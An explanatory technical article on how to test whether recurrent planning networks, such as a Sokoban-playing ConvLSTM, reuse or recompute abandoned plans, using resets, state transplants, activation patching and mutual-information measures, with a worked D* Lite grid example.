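# Incremental plan revision versus recomputation from scratch in recurrent networks

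## What it means to revise a plan or to compute a new one

A recurrent neural network applies the same computation repeatedly, each time starting from the activations (the numbers inside the network) that the previous application left behind. Some recurrent networks that learned to solve puzzles or cross mazes hold a plan in those activations, such as a route to a goal. If a door shuts, or the route turns out to end at a wall, the activations can hold a different plan a few computing steps later. An abandoned plan is one that the network held, in whole or in part, and no longer follows.

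A recurrent network can revise an earlier plan by keeping and editing parts of it, or it can compute a new plan from the current input alone, so that the earlier plan makes no difference. Telling the two apart takes care because either can produce the same change of plan, and some cases fit neither definition.

### State, iterations and environment steps

In symbols, the network computes

s(t+1) = F(s(t), x)

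where x is the input, s(t) is the recurrent state after t applications, and F is the update, which has the same weights every time. One application of F is an iteration. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, study networks of this form and give two one-line examples of what can become of a starting value. Under the rule s(t+1) = s(t) + 1, the result always depends on where the count began. Under s(t+1) = (s(t) + 1)/2, every starting value ends up at 1. Even there the start has an effect on the length of the work: from 0 the rule needs seven iterations to come within 0.01 of its end value, from 0.9 it needs four, and from 100 it needs fourteen. A state can change how long a computation takes without changing its answer.

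When a recurrent network controls an agent in a game, environment steps must be distinguished from iterations. In each environment step, the agent receives an observation and makes one move, and the network may run several iterations within that step. The main example is DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) and *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) both examine versions that run three iterations, called ticks, per environment step. The state after the third tick becomes the starting state for the next environment step, when the network receives a new x.

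Whether a recurrent network carries its state from one environment step to the next is a design choice. In *HRM-Agent*, Dang and Rawlinson (2025) distinguish "environment time" from "recurrent time" in an agent that crosses mazes with moving doors. The model they adapted began every forward pass from a random vector, but their agent can instead begin each environment step from the final state of the previous one. A network that gets a fresh state at every environment step cannot revise the plan from the previous step, because none of that plan reaches it. It could still revise a plan between iterations within a step.

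### Plans and the probes that read them

Here, a plan is a sequence of future moves that can be read from a network's internal state and that influences what the network does. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) set out these two criteria, which need separate evidence. First, a simple model must be able to extract the agent's future actions from the state with sufficient accuracy. Second, when an experimenter modifies the state, the agent's actions must match the plan that the simple model extracts from the modified state.

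The simple model is a probe. Bush and colleagues trained theirs to predict, for every square of the Sokoban board, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. DRC's activations form a grid that matches the board, so each square has its own vector g of 32 numbers. For each answer k, the probe has a weight vector w_k of the same length, making 160 weights in all. It computes the score w_k · g for each answer and picks the answer with the highest score. The correct answers come from what the agent went on to do, over 3,000 episodes for training and 1,000 others for testing. Bush and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on the raw board instead of the activations. It did far worse, which suggests that the original probe was reading something the network had worked out rather than solving the puzzle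 itself. Together, the predicted directions for all the squares usually trace connected routes from boxes to targets.

A probe may find a plan in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that plan. Researchers train the probe separately from the network, and Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that good accuracy shows a correlation between the activations and some property but leaves open whether the network relies on it. His review describes a control experiment in which a probe learned to predict a property that had no value for the network's own task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. A probe could therefore keep finding an abandoned route in the state long after that route had stopped affecting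 anything.

In the Sokoban work, a probe that predicted well could still be unreliable for changing the agent's actions. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how well each probe predicted and how often editing the activations along the probe's direction changed the agent's action to match. The probe for box movements had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100 on prediction (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms), and edits with it worked 49.3% of the time. The probe for the agent's own movements had an F1 score of 72.3, and edits with it worked 7.1% of the time. Those rates rose to 82.5% and 20.7% when an edit counted as successful if it could force any one of the alternative moves.

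Some of the shortfall comes from the probe rather than the network. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found individual channels of the state that hold the planned moves directly. Editing the agent-movement channels took effect 53.2% of the time. They concluded that the earlier probes had also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A weak causal result therefore does not show that a plan is unused, because the experimenter may have edited the wrong parts of the state. Bush and colleagues had more success on hand-made levels that offered a short route and a long one. Adding probe vectors to the state made the agent take the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer edited, compared with roughly 30% for random vectors. This shows that the plan the probes read does steer this agent in at least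 some situations.

### Four ways an old plan can matter

Let R(s) be the plan that a probe reads from state s. If the network is in state s when the input x arrives, then after k iterations it holds the plan R(Fᵏ(s, x)), where Fᵏ means k applications of the update with the same x. Now take a second state s′ that differs from s only in the plan it contains. If R(Fᵏ(s, x)) and R(Fᵏ(s′, x)) differ, the later plan depends on the earlier one, since the input is the same in both cases.

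The condition on the input matters because an old plan can also influence a new one through the agent's actions. An agent that has walked halfway down a corridor before the door shuts will plan from where it stands, so its new route will depend on the old plan even if the network kept no memory of it. The agent's position is part of x, so fixing x removes this effect.

In a small example maze, the agent stands at the west end and the goal is at the east end. A wall with a single gap separates them. Two passages of equal length, one upper and one lower, lead from the agent to the gap, and another such pair leads from the gap to the goal. A plan specifies one passage in each half, so "upper–lower" means the upper passage in the west, then the lower one in the east. At first the network holds a plan that uses the upper western passage. Then a door shuts in that passage. The new plan has to use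 the lower western passage, but both eastern passages remain equally good. We can compare two runs with the same maze and agent position, one in which the earlier plan was upper–upper and one in which it was upper–lower.

| Outcome | Later plan if the earlier one was upper–upper | Later plan if the earlier one was upper–lower | Iterations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dependence | lower–upper | lower–upper | the same in both runs |
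| Parts survive | lower–upper | lower–lower | may differ |
| Shorter work only | lower–upper | lower–upper | fewer after upper–upper |
| Dependence without resemblance | lower–lower | lower–upper | may differ |

A network revises a plan when parts of the earlier plan survive in the later one. For example, the eastern half of the later plan may be whatever the eastern half of the earlier plan was. If the later plan does not depend on the earlier one, the network has computed it from scratch.

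"Shorter work only" is the intermediate outcome. The network reaches the same plan from any starting state, a property that Anil and colleagues call path independence, but it gets there sooner when part of the answer is already in place. Dang and Rawlinson report that, in their random mazes, a state carried over from the previous environment step settled in fewer iterations than a fresh one. This is consistent with shorter work only, but settling would also be faster if parts of the old plan survived, so their measurement cannot distinguish between these two outcomes.

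A simple mechanism would produce "dependence without resemblance". Suppose that the network finds the upper western passage shut and lowers the value of every passage on the failed route, including the eastern one, which was still usable. The later plan then depends completely on the old plan even though it uses none of the same passages, so it is neither revision nor recomputation.

The number of iterations can change which row a case belongs in. Suppose the run that began with upper–lower needs five iterations to settle on lower–upper, but the network has only three before it must act. The agent then acts on an unfinished plan that still depends on the old one. With more time that dependence would disappear, so any claim about dependence has to state when the experimenter read the plan.

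Suppose an observer sees only one run, in which the decoded route switches from the upper western passage to the lower one. This switch happens in all four rows because the door forces it. The eastern half of the route only partly narrows the possibilities. If it stays the same, the network may have kept the old half, or it may have computed a new route with a rule that always breaks ties in favour of the upper passage. If it changes too, the network may have started over with a preference for lower passages, or it may be steering away from its old route. To tell these apart, the observer would need a second run with the same maze and a different earlier plan.

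Gradual change in the plan also doesn't distinguish revision from recomputation, because DRC computes gradually whether or not it is reusing an earlier plan. Bush and colleagues show that at the start of an episode, when DRC has no earlier plan for that level, it still builds its plan square by square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.

Bush and colleagues show the agent replacing an appealing but impossible route with a longer one, and in another level changing the target towards which it plans to push a box. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which the probe first decodes a plan to push the fourth box down and right, and the agent later "revises this plan". That wording fairly describes what the probe shows, but none of these examples includes a comparison run with the same board and a different earlier plan, so none establishes revision in the narrower sense. Making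 that comparison requires changing the network's state from outside, by resetting it, replacing it with the state from another run, or patching part of it.

### Keeping only the knowledge that a branch failed

A network could erase an abandoned plan and still retain the fact that it did not work. Conventional search programs record such failures explicitly. Ginsberg's *Dynamic Backtracking* (1993) uses the example of colouring a map of the United States so that neighbouring states differ. A program colours the states along the Mississippi, which cuts the map in two, then part of the west, then the east, and then gets stuck on Nevada. Older methods could jump back to the source of the problem in the west, but they discarded the finished eastern half in doing so. Ginsberg's method keeps it. The method also records each colour it has ruled out for a state, together with the current colours of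 the other states that rule it out. If the program has established that New York cannot be yellow, a change in Arizona does not affect that conclusion. When one of the states named in the reason does change colour, the program deletes the record, because the reason no longer holds.

Such a record counts as carried information, even though it lists no moves and so is not a plan, because two states that differ only in the record can lead to different results on the same input. Suppose the upper western passage of the maze has no door but winds into a dead end. The whole maze is visible, so the dead end is in x from the start, but the network needs iterations to find it. A state that already marks the passage as a dead end lets the network skip that search. Given enough iterations, the network reaches the same final plan either way, only sooner with the mark. If iterations are few, the network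 with the mark may have a finished route while the network without it is still extending a path towards the dead end.

The mark can also remain after the reason for it is gone. Suppose the door is back, and it shuts and then reopens. A network that deletes its record, as Ginsberg's program would, can use the upper passage again, but one that keeps the mark may avoid the passage even though it is open. Its plan then depends on an earlier failure that the current input no longer shows. An experimenter who looked only for surviving pieces of the old route would miss this dependence and report recomputation.

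### Why it matters for predicting an agent

People read plans from a network largely to find out what it will do next. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested how much access to an agent's internals improves such predictions in Sokoban. They trained predictors on an agent's next five actions and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, which searches explicitly through a learned model of the game, accuracy rose from 40% to 87% when the predictor could see the action sequence the search had visited most. For DRC, seeing the hidden state improved accuracy only moderately. They also note that MuZero searches again at every step, so its next search may yield different actions from the ones just read.

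How far a reading can be trusted after such a change depends on which of the four outcomes holds. If the network recomputes, the old plan is no longer a useful forecast once the input changes, but anyone who knows the new input can run a copy of the network from any state and obtain the new plan. If it revises, the undamaged parts of the old plan still predict moves, but mistakes in those parts can also persist. If the old state only shortens the work, a reader mainly has to wait until the plan has settled. Dependence without resemblance is the hardest case, because a copy started from the wrong state can give the wrong forecast, and a reader can't detect this from the visible plan. For instance, a reader who sees the agent avoid the upper passage cannot tell from the route alone whether the network rates the lower one as better or still represents a reopened door as closed.

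## How resets, transplants and patches test for reuse

To test whether an earlier plan affects a later one, an experimenter runs the same network on the same input from at least two different states. State A is the network's state when the input changes, and it holds the old plan, plan A. State B holds a different old plan, plan B. The experimenter can also start from a blank state with no plan, or copy part of one state into another and start from the mixture. Each starting state rules out only some explanations.

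### Resetting the whole state

Suppose a door shuts while the network holds plan A. The experimenter saves state A and runs two copies of the network on the new input. One continues from state A, and the other starts from a fixed blank state, usually all zeros. A probe decodes the plan after each iteration, and the experimenter records which plan each copy settles on and how many iterations, T, it takes.

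If the copies settle on different plans, something in state A affected the result, but the result may depend on state A even if they settle on the same plan. In the two-part maze, if plan A was upper–upper and the upper western passage shuts, a network that reuses the eastern half of its old plan ends at lower–upper, but so does a reset copy that breaks ties in favour of upper passages. The test reveals the reuse only when the old plan was upper–lower, because the network that reuses it then ends at lower–lower while the reset copy still ends at lower–upper.

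The iteration counts give a measure of the effort that the old state spared:

work saved = 1 − T(carried) / T(reset)

For the averaging rule s(t+1) = (s(t) + 1)/2, with 0 as the blank state, carrying over 0.9 means the run takes four iterations instead of seven, a saving of 1 − 4/7, or about 43%. Carrying over 100 means it takes fourteen, so the saving is 1 − 14/7 = −1. A planning network could also score below zero if it had to clear the old route before laying down the new one.

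When measuring T, a plan should count as stable only if it is a legal route on the new input and stays the same for a set number of further iterations. Without the first condition, a network that is slow to respond to the shut door would count as settled immediately, on a route through that door, and its work saved would be near 1. Stability should also be judged by the decoded plan rather than the activations. Anil and colleagues describe a network that solved 99.98% of its mazes even though its activations kept cycling and never settled. Some runs will not settle before the experimenter stops them. Leaving those runs out makes the condition with more of them look better than it is, so it is better to report how many there were. If the two copies settle on different plans, the ratio compares the work needed to reach two different results.

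A blank state can also slow a network down for reasons unrelated to planning. If every training episode started from zeros, the network was trained on a zero state only in opening positions. Resetting it mid-episode creates a combination that did not occur in training, and the network may need several iterations to recover. The work-saved measure would count those iterations as work saved by the old plan.

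Research on training recurrent agents shows roughly how large this effect can be. In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied game-playing agents that learn from stored fragments of past episodes. The network needs a starting state for each fragment. According to a summary by VITALab (2020), starting from zeros distorted the network's value estimates much more than starting from the state recorded at the time. The distortion was smaller by the end of the fragment, after the network had had time to recover. *Tuning the burn-in phase in training recurrent neural networks improves their performance* (2026) reports a similar disturbance in a network trained on synthetic data. The network's outputs stayed far from the correct values when training counted errors from the first step after a zero start, but came close to them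 when training ignored at least the first 12 steps. A planning network that acts after three iterations has no comparable period in which to recover from a reset.

Where possible, the experimenter should choose changed mazes that could also have been opening positions, so that the reset copy does exactly what the network does at the start of an ordinary episode. Otherwise, the experimenter can repeat the test with several substitutes for zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average activation over many inputs slightly better than zero, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. However, the average of many real states may be a state that the network never enters. A state taken from an unrelated maze is one the network produced itself, but it contains an unrelated plan that may take time to clear. Because no substitute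 is neutral, an estimate of the work saved is convincing mainly when it is similar for all of them.

### Resetting selected parts

A full reset removes the plan along with everything else in the state. To narrow down the cause, the experimenter can blank only the channels, layers or board squares that seem to hold the plan and leave the rest of state A in place. This test needs a control that blanks the same number of other parts, since almost any damage may slow a network down. Taufeeque and colleagues, for example, compared erasing plan channels in their Sokoban agent with erasing the same number of other channels.

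To test for reuse, the experimenter should blank the channels that hold the old plan only once, when the input changes, and then let them update normally. The network may need the same channels to build the new plan. If it does, holding them at zero throughout will make it fail whether or not it reuses anything.

A partial reset can miss reuse if the network stores the same content twice. Suppose two layers each hold the eastern half of the route, and the network needs only one of them to keep it. Blanking one layer changes nothing, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the network recomputed the route. Heimersheim and Nanda describe related behaviour in language models, where some components do little until another component fails and then take over its function. In one case they cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the experiment measured only about 30% of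 the disabled component's normal contribution. Blanking the two layers separately and then together would reveal the duplication.

### Exchanging states between runs with different earlier plans

In a transplant test, both states contain a plan, so neither run has to recover from a blank start. The experimenter builds two histories that end in the same input. In run A, a door blocks the lower eastern passage, so the network plans upper–upper. In run B, a door blocks the upper eastern passage, so it plans upper–lower. Both eastern doors then open again, and the experimenter uses the probe to check that each run still holds its plan. Next, the upper western door shuts in both runs. The agent's position and the maze are the same in both, so x is identical. The experimenter runs the network from state A and from state B for the same number of iterations and compares the new plans.

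If the recurrent state is all the network carries forward, this test needs no transplant. With the same update and input, putting the whole of state B into run A gives exactly what run B would have produced. The experimenter can let both runs continue instead, and the network will have reached both states by itself on that input. A transplant is still a useful check, because if the result departs from run B, the agent has some memory outside the recurrent state, such as a step counter or a store of past observations. A transplant becomes a real intervention when the two runs have different inputs, as in the alignment score that Anil and colleagues use to measure path independence.

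Editing the state is another way to create the second plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could lock the Sokoban network into either of two equally good plans by shifting its state along probe directions. When they imposed a worse plan and then stopped editing, the network usually formed a better one. An experimenter who uses this method to create plan B should therefore choose one as good as plan A, stop editing before the door shuts and check that the plan is still there.

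The new plan may resemble plan A even if the network inherited nothing from it. The measure of inheritance therefore subtracts the resemblance that appears without plan A:

inherited content = overlap(new plan given state A, plan A) − overlap(new plan given state B, plan A)

Overlap is the share of moves that two plans have in common. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) uses a related score for language models. It swaps activations between two contexts, then counts how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens match those of the context that supplied the activations. This count needs a baseline because it includes tokens that would have been likely in both contexts anyway.

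For the two-part maze, with plan A as upper–upper and plan B as upper–lower, the measures come out as follows.

| Outcome | Overlap with plan A after state A | Overlap with plan A after state B | Inherited content | Work saved from state A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dependence | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Parts survive | 1/2 | 0 | +1/2 | any value |
| Shorter work only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | above 0 |
| Dependence without resemblance | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | any value |

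Inherited content is negative when the network avoids its old route. A network that keeps old segments in some mazes and avoids them in others could therefore average zero, so the spread across mazes matters as well as the average.

The two histories in this example also leave a confound. In run A, the network's input showed a shut door in the lower eastern passage. If the network's state still represents that door as shut, the new plan will use the upper eastern passage again because of an outdated map, even if the network has discarded the old plan. The inherited-content score would still be +1/2.

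To separate the two explanations, the experimenter needs runs in which the old plan isn't the one the door history produced. One option is to repeat run A's door history but edit in plan B, and to repeat run B's history with plan A. If the eastern half of the new plan follows the old plan under both door histories, the network has reused part of the old plan. If it follows the door history under both old plans, the network has kept a map. The same design works for other things a state might hold, such as a record of which squares the agent has visited.

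### How much overlap the maze forces

Two routes through the same maze usually share moves because only one corridor leaves the start or only one leads into the goal. The following invented numbers illustrate how much this matters.

A network has an old plan of 12 moves. A door shuts, and the network settles on a new plan that shares 7 of those moves. To test how much of this overlap comes from reuse, the experimenter resets the network to a blank state and gives it the same maze and agent position, with the door still shut. The plan it computes shares 6 of the 12 moves with the old plan. Since the network can reach that overlap without access to the old plan, only 1 of the 12 moves, or about 8%, can be credited to reuse.

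Here the blank run replaces state B in the formula. This is convenient when no second history is available, but it brings back the risk that the network behaves oddly from a blank start.

The figure of 1 in 12 can also understate how much the network kept, because the network had no choice about some moves. Suppose every legal route shares 5 of the 12 old moves, and the shut door rules out another 3. The network was then free to keep or change only 4. The plan from state A kept 2 of these, and the plan from the blank state happened to include 1. The difference of 1 move is the inherited content, which is 25% of the 4 moves where inheritance was possible. The experimenter should report both figures and identify the forced moves by listing the legal routes with an ordinary search program, rather than by judging from the network's own plans.

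A net difference of one move can also hide larger differences. If the plan from state A kept the first two free moves and the blank plan matched only the third, the old state would have changed three of the four choices, adding two matches and removing one. Comparing the two new plans directly would show this. With only one maze, a difference of one move may only reflect how the network breaks ties, so the calculation needs many mazes and several old plans for each.

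### Measuring dependence across many runs

Conditional mutual information summarises many such comparisons in one number. Let O be the old plan, N the new plan and X the current input. The quantity is

I(O; N | X) = Σ p(x, o, n) · log₂ [ p(o, n | x) / ( p(o | x) · p(n | x) ) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of input, old plan and new plan. It gives the number of bits that the old plan provides about the new plan to someone who already knows the input. It is zero exactly when the two plans are independent for every input.

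In a fixed maze, suppose the old plan used the upper eastern passage in half the runs and the lower one in the other half. If the new plan always keeps the old plan's passage, the conditional mutual information is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if the new plan always switches, because the old plan still predicts the new one perfectly. It falls to about 0.19 bits if the network keeps the old passage in three runs out of four, and to 0 if the network ignores the old plan. The measure therefore detects any dependence on the old plan, and inherited content is still needed to distinguish keeping the old passage from avoiding it.

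Conditioning on the input removes the dependence between the old and new plans that comes from their sharing a maze. Suppose the goal is in the north in half the mazes and in the south in the other half, and every plan, old or new, leads to the goal. Across all the runs, an old plan that goes north predicts a new plan that goes north, even in a network with no memory. The ordinary mutual information is 1 bit, but the conditional mutual information is 0, because once the maze is known, the old plan adds no information about the new one.

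The calculation also fails if each input occurs with only one old plan. In that case p(o | x) is 1, every term in the sum is log₂ 1 = 0, and the result is zero for any network, including one that copies its old plan exactly. Recordings of normal play come close to this, because the network rarely reaches the same position twice with different old plans. To vary the old plan, the experimenter has to bring the network to the same input through several histories.

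Conditional mutual information between the old and new plans measures only an association when it is computed from recorded runs. The old plan might predict the new one only because both reflect a map held elsewhere in the state. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that associations in recorded activations do not support claims about the effects of intervening on those activations. If the experimenter assigns old plans at random, by editing the state before the door shuts, the same quantity measures an effect of the assignment.

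There are so many possible routes that comparing whole routes over a modest number of runs will make the new plan appear to depend on the old one by chance. Measuring one choice at a time, such as whether to take the eastern passage, is safer. Shuffling the old plans among runs with the same input shows how much apparent dependence chance alone produces.

### Patching the abandoned segment

A transplant changes the whole state, whereas activation patching can change just the part that relates to the segment the network dropped. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the usual procedure for language models. The experimenter picks two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on the source prompt and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the destination prompt, overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones. The change in output shows the effect of the copied activations.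 *PLOT* (2026) describes the corresponding operation on a hypothesised variable, called an interchange intervention. This intervention replaces only that variable with its value from the source, keeps the destination's input fixed and recomputes everything downstream. For a plan, the two runs share the current input but differ in what the network planned earlier.

In the example maze, the abandoned segment is the upper western passage. The network planned upper–upper in run A and lower–upper in a third run, C. After the door shuts, the experimenter copies the activations for the western squares from run C into run A. The eastern squares keep their run A activations, and both old plans used the upper passage there. The patch removes the trace of the failed segment but also supplies a correct western half, so a faster result is hard to interpret. The network's choice of eastern passage is more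 informative. A network that lowers its estimate of the whole route after a failure would choose the lower eastern passage with the trace in place and might return to the upper one without it.

Copying the trace from run A into run C tests the opposite direction, and the two directions can give different results. Suppose the network marks down the eastern passage only if its state records both that the western passage failed and that the two passages belonged to the same route. Removing either record from run A stops the effect, but adding only one to a run that has neither does not produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an AND gate and contrast it with an OR gate, where either record is enough by itself. Adding one record then produces the effect, but removing one of the two does not stop it. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss a component that matters.

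A patch that changes nothing is hard to interpret unless the experimenter knows that it could have changed something. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) therefore uses a positive control, testing the same kind of patch on pairs of examples where it should work. A planning experiment can run this control before the door shuts, while both eastern passages are open and equally good. If patching the eastern squares changes the agent's route at that point but doesn't affect the new plan after the door shuts, the second result is evidence against reuse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends a negative control, patching in unrelated states to measure how much any disturbance changes the output.

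### Patches that succeed or fail for the wrong reason

A partial patch can leave the network's state inconsistent. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the box, the agent or the target was, and they suspect that some of their patches failed because activations on other squares still belonged to the old plan. In a test of reuse, those old activations may overwrite the patch within an iteration or two, or the conflict may slow the network, which could be mistaken for an effect of the abandoned plan.

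*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how combining parts of states from normal runs can produce a state outside the network's natural range. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. The paper also reports that three common kinds of intervention moved language models' activations away from their natural distribution.

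A patch that moves a state outside the natural distribution has no unwanted effect on the output if later layers ignore the direction of the move. But Grant and colleagues also construct a small network in which a patch produces the expected answer through a unit that is inactive for every natural example of that answer. An experimenter who saw only the output would take the patch as confirmation. In an extended version of the network, the same patch seems safe in one context but changes the answer to a third option in another. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched states diverge and repeating the intervention in other contexts.

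*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes an automatic check of this kind. It fits a normal distribution to activations from ordinary runs and flags any patched activation more than two units away, using a distance that accounts for how the activations vary together. If a flagged patch produces at least 10% of the original difference in output, the library marks it as possibly spurious. Both cut-offs are defaults, not established limits. For plans, the ordinary runs should come from the same stage of replanning, because a state that is common early in an episode may be very unusual just after a door shuts. It also helps to patch the whole segment in every layer, including the squares where it joins the rest of the route.

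Probes bring a different risk, because a direction trained to produce an effect can succeed even if the network never uses it. This weakens the standard check on whether a network uses what a probe reads, which is to edit the activations along the probe's direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Parasite Features* with a language model that adds two-digit numbers. They trained an intervention to swap the "carry the one" value between sums, so that the model would answer 81 instead of 91 for 27 + 64. A slightly more flexible method than the standard one learned to do this well by combining two directions. Activations along one differed between sums with and without a carry, and editing along the other raised or lowered the answer by ten.

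When Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions that the intervention relied on, the model's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model could evidently add without the supposed carry feature, though Sutter and colleagues caution that other components can compensate for a deletion. An earlier paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), described a narrower version of the problem, in which one of the two directions has no effect on the output. Sutter and colleagues report an objection to that paper, which is that a genuine feature may lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so a patch that uses such directions isn't automatically misleading.

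The same thing could happen with an abandoned plan. One direction in the state might preserve the old route as an unused leftover, while another controls the current route. A learned patch that joined them would make the new plan follow the old one, and the experimenter would report that the new plan inherits from the old one in a network that normally recomputes everything. To check for this, the experimenter can delete the patched direction and see whether the new plan changes. Patching parts of the state that were not selected for their effect, such as whole channels, is also safer. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) makes a related argument for its own method, which divides the state into parts that share as little information as possible and doesn't search for the largest patching effect.

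Comparing two complete runs with the same input but different old plans avoids most of these problems, since neither run contains an artificial state. If both runs produce the same new plan but a patch changes it, the patch is probably creating the dependence on the old plan itself. If the new plans differ, patching can help locate the cause. The experimenter can also infer the plan from the agent's later moves instead of using a probe. This works only while both runs receive the same observations, which ends after the first move that differs.

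### Continuing or restarting with the same budget

Some networks must answer after a fixed number of iterations, and many runs may not have settled by then. The experimenter can compare results at the deadline instead of measuring T. As an invented example, suppose the limit is 30 iterations and a door shuts after the tenth. One copy of the network continues from state A for the remaining 20 iterations, and another restarts from a blank state, also with 20. If continuing solves 80 mazes out of 100 and restarting solves 65, keeping the old state solves 15 more mazes by the deadline. If a restart with the full 30 iterations also solves 80, keeping the old state saves about ten iterations.

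The restarted and continued runs must have the same number of iterations, because extra iterations may improve the plan whatever the starting state. Comparing a restart of 30 iterations with a continuation of 20 would mix the effect of losing the old state with the effect of having more time.

If the input has not changed since the run began, restarting a deterministic network from the same blank state only repeats the earlier computation. The restarted copy needs a different starting state, and preferably several, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky start. The experimenter should also decide in advance which runs to restart. If only runs that look stuck are restarted, the comparison applies to those runs and is weak evidence of how useful the carried state is in general.

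A continuing run can beat a restart because its state holds part of the old plan, a map or a record of failed routes, but comparing the two runs doesn't show which. A continuing run can also lose for a reason unrelated to planning, such as having a state unlike any that arose in training. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) studied recurrent language models that get worse on texts longer than those in their training. They compared each model's predictions from the full text with its predictions from only the recent part. Tokens from far back strongly affected the failing models, and their states late in a long text differed from any that arose in training. After 500 more training steps in which each text began from the final state of another, models trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens could handle 128,000.

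A maze network that has run for longer than usual may have the same trouble. The control is a run of equal length in which the network never had to abandon a plan, continued and restarted in the same way. If the restarted network does better there too, the length of the run is enough to explain why the continued network did worse.

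## Search programs that repair a plan or start over

Hand-written planning programs can be used to check these tests, because anyone can read the code to see what they do with earlier results. When the map changes, some route-finding programs discard everything, while others correct their stored distances. Programs that plan sequences of actions, such as the steps of a delivery, may keep the old plan itself and change only the part that failed.

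### From A* to D* Lite

A* is a standard program for finding a shortest path. For each cell s that it reaches, it records g(s), the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to s. It also uses h(s), an estimate of the remaining distance that is never too high. At each step, it takes the cell with the smallest g(s) + h(s) and updates the distances of its neighbours. The number of these steps, called expansions, is a common measure of effort. If a wall appears later, A* starts over without any of the distances it recorded.

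Koenig and Likhachev (2001), in _Incremental A*_, introduced a version called Lifelong Planning A*, or LPA*. Its first search is the same as that of A*, but it keeps the g-values afterwards. For each cell it also computes a one-step lookahead value from the stored distances of the neighbours:

rhs(s) = min over neighbours s′ of [ g(s′) + c(s′, s) ]

Here c(s′, s) is the length of the step from s′ to s, and rhs is 0 at the cell where the search began. If g(s) and rhs(s) are equal, the stored distance g(s) is consistent with the distances stored for neighboring cells. When a cell becomes blocked, LPA* recomputes rhs for the cells next to the change and queues only those where g and rhs differ. It processes the cell with the smallest min(g, rhs) + h first and breaks ties by the smaller min(g, rhs).

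If the stored distance g is larger than the lookahead value rhs, a shorter route has appeared, and the program lowers g to rhs. If g is smaller, it relied on a route that no longer exists, so the program sets g to infinity and returns the cell to the queue if there is still a route through some neighbour. Either change can make the two numbers disagree in neighbouring cells. The search ends when the numbers agree at the target and no queued cell has a higher priority than the target. Cells still in the queue may keep wrong distances because they can no longer affect the route.

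LPA* measures distances from a fixed start, which doesn't suit a robot that moves. _D* Lite_ (Koenig and Likhachev, 2002) therefore searches from the goal and stores each cell's distance to it, which stays valid as the robot moves. The robot follows a shortest path by always stepping to the neighbour with the lowest sum of step cost and stored distance. Koenig and Likhachev prove that neither program expands a cell more than twice per search, and that LPA* never expands a cell whose stored distance was already right.

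### A worked grid with one closed cell

The two-part maze fits on a grid of seven columns and three rows. The agent is at A2, the goal is at G2, and D2 is the gap between the halves. Each move goes up, down, left or right and adds 1 to the path length. The number in each open cell is its distance to the goal, and # marks a wall.

```
      A   B   C   D   E   F   G
1     9   8   7   #   3   2   1
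2    10   #   6   5   4   #   0
3     9   8   7   #   3   2   1
```

In this example, both programs search from the goal, and h is the number of columns plus rows between a cell and the agent. The first search expands all 17 open cells. Four routes tie at 10 moves, and a rule that prefers upper passages selects upper–upper.

Now B1 closes. A* starts again and expands 15 cells, which is every open cell except A1. D* Lite expands two:

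1. B1 has a stored distance of 8, but no route leads through it any more, so its lookahead value is infinite. The program sets the stored distance to infinity.
2. A1 has a stored distance of 9, which relied on B1. Its only other neighbour is A2, at 10, so its lookahead value is 11. The program sets the stored distance to infinity and puts A1 back in the queue.

The search then stops because the agent's cell, A2, still has a stored distance and lookahead value of 10, thanks to A3, and A1 now has a lower priority than A2. D* Lite never gives A1 its correct distance of 11, because no shortest route from A2 goes through A1.

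Both programs return the same new route, lower–upper, with 10 moves, so comparing only the final plans would not show that D* Lite reused earlier computation. Its work saved, the measure from the reset test, is 1 − 2/15, or about 87%.

The transplant test gives the same result. F3 starts shut in run A and F1 starts shut in run B, so the old plans are again upper–upper and upper–lower. The shut eastern cell then reopens at the same moment as B1 closes. D* Lite needs four expansions in each run, two to correct the east and two for B1 and A1. E1 and E3 both end at a distance of 3, so the tie-breaking rule picks the upper passage and both runs settle on lower–upper. The inherited content is zero, and the work saved is 1 − 4/15, or about 73%.

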